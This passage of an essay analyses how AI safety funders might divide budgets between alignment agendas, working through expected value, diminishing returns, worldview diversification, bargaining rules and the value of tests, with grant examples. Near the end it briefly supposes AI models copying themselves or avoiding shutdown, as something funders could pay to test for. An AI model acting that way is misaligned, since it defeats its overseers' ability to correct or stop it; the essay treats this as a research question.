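If r is 0.8, her expected second score is 7.8, so most of her enthusiasm will probably last. If r is 0.3, it is 4.8, and it should be a little lower if her colleagues gave low scores, because their scores are evidence too. Asking champions to score their favourites again after a few weeks, among other projects and without their old notes, would cost little compared with a million-dollar grant.

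A lasting score could still reflect the champion's personal taste. To check, the funder could show the proposal to someone outside the panel who shares the champion's view of the main cruxes. For MIRI, that might be another researcher who doubts that prosaic methods will scale but has no connection with the institute. If that person is also enthusiastic, the score is more likely to reflect the worldview than the champion's taste. If not, the champion should have to explain what the other person missed.

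## Dividing a budget between worldviews

After scoring each agenda, a funder still has to decide how much money each one gets. Being unsure which of two camps is right isn't enough to justify splitting the money between them, even if a split seems fair or prudent.

### When a split does more good

In the two-agenda example, a funder with a credence of 0.5 that prosaic methods scale scores the prosaic agenda at 5.5 and the theoretical one at 4.5. If returns are constant, so that every $1 million does as much good as the one before, each million moved from the theoretical agenda to the prosaic one adds one point of expected value. A funder who cares only about expected value should therefore give the whole budget to the prosaic agenda.

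That looks reckless, since there is an even chance that prosaic methods fail and the whole budget does little good. Investors spread their money to avoid results like that, because losing everything would hurt them more than doubling their money would help. But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, points out in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) that philanthropists who fail to do any good face no special penalty comparable to bankruptcy.

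A split does pay if each extra dollar does less good than the last. Suppose value grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. If a share x of the budget goes to the prosaic agenda, the total is

value = 5.5√x + 4.5√(1 − x)

At the best split, the last dollar does equal good on both sides, since otherwise the funder could gain by moving it. That means

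5.5 / (2√x) = 4.5 / (2√(1 − x))

and, after squaring and rearranging,

x / (1 − x) = 5.5² / 4.5² = 30.25 / 20.25

So x is about 0.60. For the panel of three optimists and one pessimist, whose average scores were 6.85 and 3.45, the same formula gives about 0.80. The shares depend on the squares of the scores and don't match the credences, which were 0.5 and 0.65.

Other curves give other splits. If value grows as spending to the power k, the exponent 2 in the last formula becomes 1/(1 − k):

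| Returns | Good done by ten times the money | Split at 5.5 and 4.5 | Split at 6.85 and 3.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 times | 100 to 0 | 100 to 0 |
| k = 0.9 | 7.9 times | 88 to 12 | 99.9 to 0.1 |
| Square root (k = 0.5) | 3.2 times | 60 to 40 | 80 to 20 |
| k = 0.3 | 2 times | 57 to 43 | 73 to 27 |

The last row matches Karnofsky's rough guess in 2016 for causes such as risks from advanced AI, once a funder was already giving tens of millions of dollars a year. Some more recent evidence supports a flatter decline. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), wrote that his technical safety team had roughly tripled both its staff and its grants within a year. His *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) reports that the team thinks the good done per dollar stayed about the same. But the team was judging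 its own grants. The new staff also opened up new research areas, so the result doesn't show that any single agenda could absorb three times the money equally well.

If returns grow with the square root of funding, a funder doesn't need a precise split. When the prosaic agenda scores 5.5 and the other scores 4.5, the best split gives a total of 7.11, an even split gives 7.07, and funding only the prosaic agenda gives 5.5. Even with scores of 6.85 and 3.45, an even split loses only about 5% of the best total.

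### Counting other funders' money

Returns to an agenda diminish with the total that all funders spend on it. Suppose other funders have put $80 million into prosaic work and $10 million into theory, and a new funder has $60 million. With square-root returns and scores of 5.5 for prosaic work and 4.5 for theory, the combined $150 million should divide into about $90 million and $60 million. The new funder should therefore give $10 million to prosaic work and $50 million to theory, even though it rates prosaic work slightly higher. If it had only $5 million, all of it should go to theory. Small donors rarely need to split, and Karnofsky doesn't recommend diversification even for someone giving $100,000 a year.

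Coefficient Giving can't rely on others to balance its choices in this way. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest that relies on rough estimates, puts Coefficient Giving's expected AI safety giving for 2026 at $1 billion, out of about $1.8 billion for all funders with a 2026 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, Jaan Tallinn, favours restrictions on AI such as speed limits and off-switches, but the digest's estimate for the fund is only about $30 million. If Coefficient Giving thought such restrictions deserved a tenth of the $1.8 billion, Tallinn's fund could cover only a sixth of that.

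AI companies also pay for prosaic work, partly because well-behaved models are easier to sell. To the extent that this work lowers risk, philanthropic funders should count it when dividing their budgets, which is a reason to give more to theory and governance.

Topping up also works badly if other funders are doing the same. If the others respond to the new funder's $50 million by withdrawing their $10 million from theory, the total falls short again. Each funder might also wait for the others to pay. Funders can avoid this by agreeing on who pays for what. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* presents such agreement as part of the platform's purpose.

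### Worldview diversification

Karnofsky used the term "worldview diversification" for putting significant resources behind each worldview that a funder finds highly plausible. The worldviews he had in mind differ much more than those of AI safety camps. For example, he estimated that campaigns against battery cages do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the best malaria charity if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a person's. If chickens don't matter, the campaigns do no good.

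Gaps that large are an argument against diversifying. If a dollar would do 10,000 times as much good under one worldview as under the others, funding that worldview has the highest expected value even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Karnofsky resists this conclusion because he distrusts such calculations, and he tends to think that the plausible worldviews have roughly similar expected value, all things considered.

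If they do, his curve favours spreading the money. Suppose $1 million does 5 units of good under the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit under each of the others. A funder who spreads $10 million evenly gets 5 + 9 = 14 units. Putting it all behind the best worldview gets 5 × 2 = 10, because ten times the money does only twice the good. The two options would tie if $1 million did 9 units of good under the best worldview. The ideal split on the same curve gives the best worldview about 53% of the money, for a total of 15.7 units.

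Karnofsky also gives reasons for dividing a budget that don't depend on diminishing returns, such as keeping options open. If a funder later comes to prefer a different field, it will already have staff and grantees there. AI safety offers an example of a small early investment that led to much more. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* describes how $143,000 from four regrantors in 2023 launched a research group called Timaeus. The group later merged with Resolution, an alignment organisation that received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund picked this example because it was a success, so it shows that small grants can lead to large ones but not how often they do.

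A funder can sometimes keep an option open while giving up little expected value. Suppose a funder at even credence puts 5% of this year's budget into theory, although constant returns favour giving it all to prosaic work. This lowers expected value by 0.05 × (5.5 − 4.5) = 0.05 points. If there is a 10% chance that the funder's credence in scaling will fall to 0.2 before next year's grants, theory will then be worth 6.6 and prosaic work 2.8, so having a theory field to fund is worth 0.1 × 3.8 = 0.38 points. But that assumes that the 5% keeps the field alive, that nobody else would have done so, and that there is time to use the option. If the chance of changing course in time were only 1%, the option would be worth 0.038 points, less than the 0.05 given up. This argument supports a modest reserve for the less favoured agenda, whatever the funder's credence in it.

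Supporting several schools also attracts more people. Karnofsky mentions this benefit for his own staff, and it probably matters more for researchers, since someone who thinks prosaic methods are hopeless is unlikely to do good prosaic work just because a grant pays for it. Once the willing prosaic researchers have enough money, more funding mainly raises their salaries or pays for weaker projects. This is one reason to expect diminishing returns within an agenda, so a funder who has already allowed for diminishing returns shouldn't count this effect again.

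Karnofsky's argument about learning is weaker for AI safety. If a funder backs ten independent causes that each have a 10% chance of success, it has a 65% chance of at least one success, and the failure of all ten would suggest that it is doing something wrong. But AI safety agendas often depend on the same cruxes, so they may fail together, and a success may never be visible.

### Disagreements over facts and over values

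Karnofsky's remaining argument is about fairness. He imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will become rich. They might agree that whoever does will give some money to each of the others' causes. On his curve, the rich person would lose at most half of what the money could have done for their own cause, while everyone else would gain a great deal.

People who want different things have good reason to make that agreement. But AI safety camps mostly share the goal of avoiding a catastrophe and disagree about how to do it. Before learning which of them would control the money, a believer in prosaic methods and a believer in theory should both want it to go wherever it would reduce risk most, so neither is wronged if it all goes to the other's agenda.

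Bargaining models have the same limitation, since philosophers designed them for people who are unsure what is morally right. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024) credits Nick Bostrom and others with the idea of treating moral theories as delegates to a parliament. An earlier draft by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, makes the idea precise by choosing the option with the highest value of

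(u₁ − d₁)^p × (u₂ − d₂)^(1 − p)

Here p is the person's credence in the first theory, u₁ is the option's value under that theory, and d₁ is the value under that theory of the outcome if bargaining fails. The terms u₂ and d₂ are the same quantities for the second theory. Suppose only the first charity has value under the first theory and only the second charity has value under the second, both with constant returns, and d₁ and d₂ are zero. If a share x goes to the first charity, the expression becomes x^p × (1 − x)^(1 − p), which is highest when x = p. A person with 60% credence in the first theory should therefore give the first charity 60% of the money.

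Multiplying one theory's values by 100 wouldn't change this split. That is useful if two moral theories have no common unit, as when one counts animal suffering and the other doesn't. But AI safety camps can both measure their work by how much it lowers the chance of catastrophe. A funder that split its budget between them this way would ignore some of what it knows about effectiveness, because an agenda that was ten times as effective if its worldview was right wouldn't get any more money.

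In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd also defends splitting in proportion to credence, with each moral theory getting its own share of the money to spend or trade. Plant (2022) explores a similar approach in *Wheeling and dealing*. But Lloyd thinks proportional splits are usually a mistake when the uncertainty is about facts. He describes investors who put four-fifths of their savings into bonds because their provider offered four bond funds and one share fund. A funder would make the same mistake by treating interpretability and control as separate camps and giving each a full share.

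Lloyd says that bets on facts can average out in a way that bets on values can't. Someone who bets on a die thousands of times will almost certainly do best by maximising expected value, whereas a moral theory that is wrong about one choice will be wrong about all similar ones. The big AI safety cruxes are factual, but they resemble moral theories in this respect. If prosaic methods don't scale, every grant that relied on them will disappoint. A funder therefore can't expect good and bad luck to cancel out across its grants, but this is a reason to split the budget only if the funder cares about something besides expected value.

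Even for moral uncertainty, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively prefer a form of expected value to bargaining. One problem is that, with constant returns, their bargaining rule rates splitting a budget 60 to 40 and tossing a weighted coin for all of it as equally good. Few people who want to split their giving would be happy with the coin toss. The answer can also depend on whether a person bargains over choices separately or together, and a funder has no obvious basis for choosing between deciding grant by grant and deciding year by year.

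A bargain makes more sense when AI safety raters really disagree about values. In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) proposed dividing money into "buckets" for worldviews that differ on questions such as the moral weight of animals and of future people. A dispute about whether prosaic methods scale would mostly fall within one bucket, so the scheme wouldn't settle how to divide money between the two camps.

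### Anthropic's three scenarios

One AI developer has published a portfolio argument that does concern the difficulty of alignment. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the possibilities into three:

| Scenario | How hard safety is | What Anthropic planned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Existing techniques are largely enough | Speed up beneficial uses and reduce present-day harms |
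| Intermediate | Catastrophe is plausible, but enough focused work can prevent it | Find and spread safe ways to train powerful systems |
| Pessimistic | Nobody can control systems much more capable than people | Gather evidence of this and try to get the world to stop |

Anthropic aimed its research mainly at the intermediate scenarios, where it expected research to make the most difference. This follows the credence-times-value calculation, which can give a very different budget from a split in proportion to credence. Suppose the three scenarios have credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a research programme is worth 1, 10 and 0 in them. The programme scores 4.4, of which 4.0 comes from the intermediate scenario.

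The plan also includes work that is useful in every scenario. Better ways to measure a system's safety would confirm that systems are safe in an optimistic world, guide developers in an intermediate one and help persuade governments in a pessimistic one.

A pessimist could object that the plan depends on recognising a pessimistic world in time. Anthropic concedes that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot, and says it should assume it may be in such a world until it has enough evidence otherwise. It also argues that safety researchers need to work with the most advanced models, but admits this could speed up dangerous technology. A company that sells those models has a financial reason to accept that trade-off, so a funder without that incentive might reasonably weigh it differently.

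### How two large funders spread their money

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. The grants it describes cover quite different kinds of work:

| Grantee | Amount | Purpose |
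|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Rigorous alignment research |
| Redwood Research | Over $70 million for two years | Technical research, including control |
| Epoch AI | $68 million for three years | Data and benchmarks on AI progress |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety |

Coefficient Giving openly hedges on when transformative AI will arrive. One team plans for its arrival within a few years, while the others specialise by theme and hedge across timelines. Its announcement doesn't mention a similar hedge on whether prosaic methods will scale.

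The mix also depends on who works there. Mendel says that when his team doesn't fund something, it is often because the team lacks the time, or the expertise to tell good proposals from bad. A colleague commented that without Mendel there would have been fewer and weaker grants for interpretability and theory. Another commenter argued that people who think alignment is very hard get little money because most of the grantmakers don't share their technical view of the problem. The commenter also admitted that many of these people are poor at explaining the prosaic researchers' side, which would make them less persuasive.

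Coefficient Giving has since made it easier for one enthusiast to get a grant approved. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Tsimerman's was approved 12 days after the first conversation. This helps an unusual agenda if someone on the staff understands it, but if nobody does, a larger budget may not help, because staff time is the main limit on what the organisation can do. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, staff closed a request for proposals to spend more time finding people to fill gaps. For a funder short of staff time, hiring a grantmaker from a neglected camp might do more to diversify the portfolio than setting aside money for that camp.

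The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spreads its money more thinly. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and £27 million across 60 projects averages £450,000 each. Grantees include LawZero, a non-profit trying to build an AI system without goals of its own, and economists who study how incentives and information could help control AI. UK AISI says it funds this range because alignment needs many disciplines. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* adds that UK AISI deliberately focused on areas it thinks the safety community underrates, so its choices depend partly on what other funders leave out.

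The programme covers more than one view of how hard alignment is. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists two aims: stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try, and designing systems that don't try. Someone who doubts the second is possible could still value the first. But UK AISI doesn't present these aims as a hedge between worldviews. It also acknowledges that many of its alignment questions concern scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge. The programme is now closed, and the institute is unlikely to run a similar one in 2026.

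### When agendas work against each other

Splitting is riskier when one camp thinks the other's agenda does harm. Suppose one project campaigns to delay powerful AI, and another helps companies release it sooner by making it better behaved. Each $1 million has these values:

| | Delay would help | Delay would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign for delay | 6 | −4 |
| Help with faster release | −6 | 4 |

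At even credence, the campaign scores 1 and the release project −1. If the funder gives them equal amounts, their effects cancel in both worlds. Giving everything to the campaign is still best with square-root returns, because the total, √x − √(1 − x), where x is the campaign's share of the budget, is highest at x = 1.

Real agendas rarely cancel out so exactly. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made models both more useful and better behaved. Anthropic notes that the safety community often debates whether this was "really" safety research, and argues that it was, partly because later safety techniques built on it. A funder could accept that argument but still worry that the work sped up AI. That funder might then favour prosaic projects with less commercial value, such as tests for deception.

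Some funders might want to give each camp a veto over projects it considers harmful. Suppose a project is worth 5 in one world, which has a credence of 0.8, and −30 in the other. Its score is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 30 = −2, so the funder should reject it even without a veto. If the harm were only −1, the score would be 3.8 and a veto would block a good project. But a rater can also block any project through its score by entering −1,000. Allowing each camp two vetoes a year would limit this, because a camp would have to save them for the projects it feared most.

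Separate funders can also trade. Suppose two funders each plan a project that they value at 4 and that the other values at −5. If both drop their projects, each is better off by 1 point and has money left for something else. Lloyd's model allows moral theories to make similar contracts, including ones about future decisions. Real funders would have to trust each other to keep their promises, and it may be hard to tell a cancelled project from one that the other side never intended to fund. A single funder doesn't need to trade with itself, since it can count both effects when it calculates expected value.

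The easiest conflicts to resolve are those where both camps like a third option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grantmaker who is unsure whether animals matter morally and has four applications:

| Application | Value if animals matter | Value if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
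| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

The rat research can be ruled out because cash for poor communities is better on both views. With equal credence in each view, the disease project has the highest average, at 12. It is also the choice under the bargaining rule if each view's fallback is the worst of the other three options.

In the two-agenda example, a third agenda worth 6 in both worlds would beat the other two at any credence between about 0.29 and 0.56. Measuring how dangerous AI systems are might be such an agenda, since Anthropic expected it to help in every scenario. The funder should still ask both camps why they like it, in case they expect it to have opposite effects.

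### What settling a crux is worth

Instead of dividing its money under uncertainty, a funder could spend some of it on reducing the uncertainty. At even credence and constant returns, the best it can do without an answer is to fund the prosaic agenda for 5.5. If it could learn whether prosaic methods scale before choosing, it would get 10 in one world and 8 in the other:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9

The answer is therefore worth 3.5 points. The funder could spend up to 39% of its budget on getting it and be no worse off, because the remaining 61% would then do as much good as the full budget does now. With square-root returns, the answer raises the expected total from 7.11 to 9.06, and the funder should pay at most 38% of its budget for it.

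Real tests are less reliable. Suppose a test gives the right answer 60% of the time in either world. At even credence, a favourable result raises the funder's credence to 0.6 and the prosaic agenda's score to 6.4. An unfavourable one lowers it to 0.4, and the funder switches to theory for 5.2. The average is 5.8, so the test is worth only 0.3. The same calculation for other tests gives:

| How often the test is right | Worth at a credence of 0.5 | Worth at a credence of 0.8 |
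|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.3 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.4 |

An optimist with a credence of 0.8 gains nothing from the 80% test, because even an unfavourable result would only lower that credence to 0.5, and the prosaic agenda would still lead. Firm believers may therefore see little point in research that a torn funder should be willing to pay for. If the torn funder had $1 billion, even the 60% test would be worth up to about $50 million. If returns diminish, the optimist would also gain a little by adjusting the split.

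Finding out which worldview is right is worth less when a good compromise is available. In one of Lloyd's examples, someone torn between two moral theories can buy something worth 900 under either theory, or pay an oracle to reveal the right one and then get something worth 1,000, so the oracle is worth at most 100.

### Tests a funder could buy

A funder could pay for larger versions of the experiments on whether alignment training carries over to new situations, using a series of increasingly capable models. It could pay independent groups to check whether models copy themselves or avoid shutdown. It could also fund a theoretical agenda such as ARC's long enough to see whether it fails early. From that, the funder would learn more about the value of theory than about whether prosaic methods scale, but both affect how to split the budget.

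Few of these tests would be decisive, because they use existing models to answer a question about much more capable ones. Anthropic warns that the most pessimistic worlds may look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Suppose today's models would pass a test 95% of the time if prosaic methods scale and 85% of the time if they don't. A pass would raise a credence of 0.5 only to 0.53. A failure would lower it to 0.25, enough to switch agendas, but the chance of a failure is only one in ten. Tests that an unsafe model would probably fail today would be much more informative, if researchers can design them.

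The value of a test also depends on how long it takes. Suppose that holding back the budget for a year would reduce the good it does by 20%. A perfect answer would still be worth waiting for, since 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 is more than the 5.5 available now. The 80% test would also be worth waiting for, at 5.9, but waiting for the 60% test would yield only 4.6. If only the 60% test were available, the funder would do better to make most of its grants now and run the test alongside them, so that the result can inform next year's budget.
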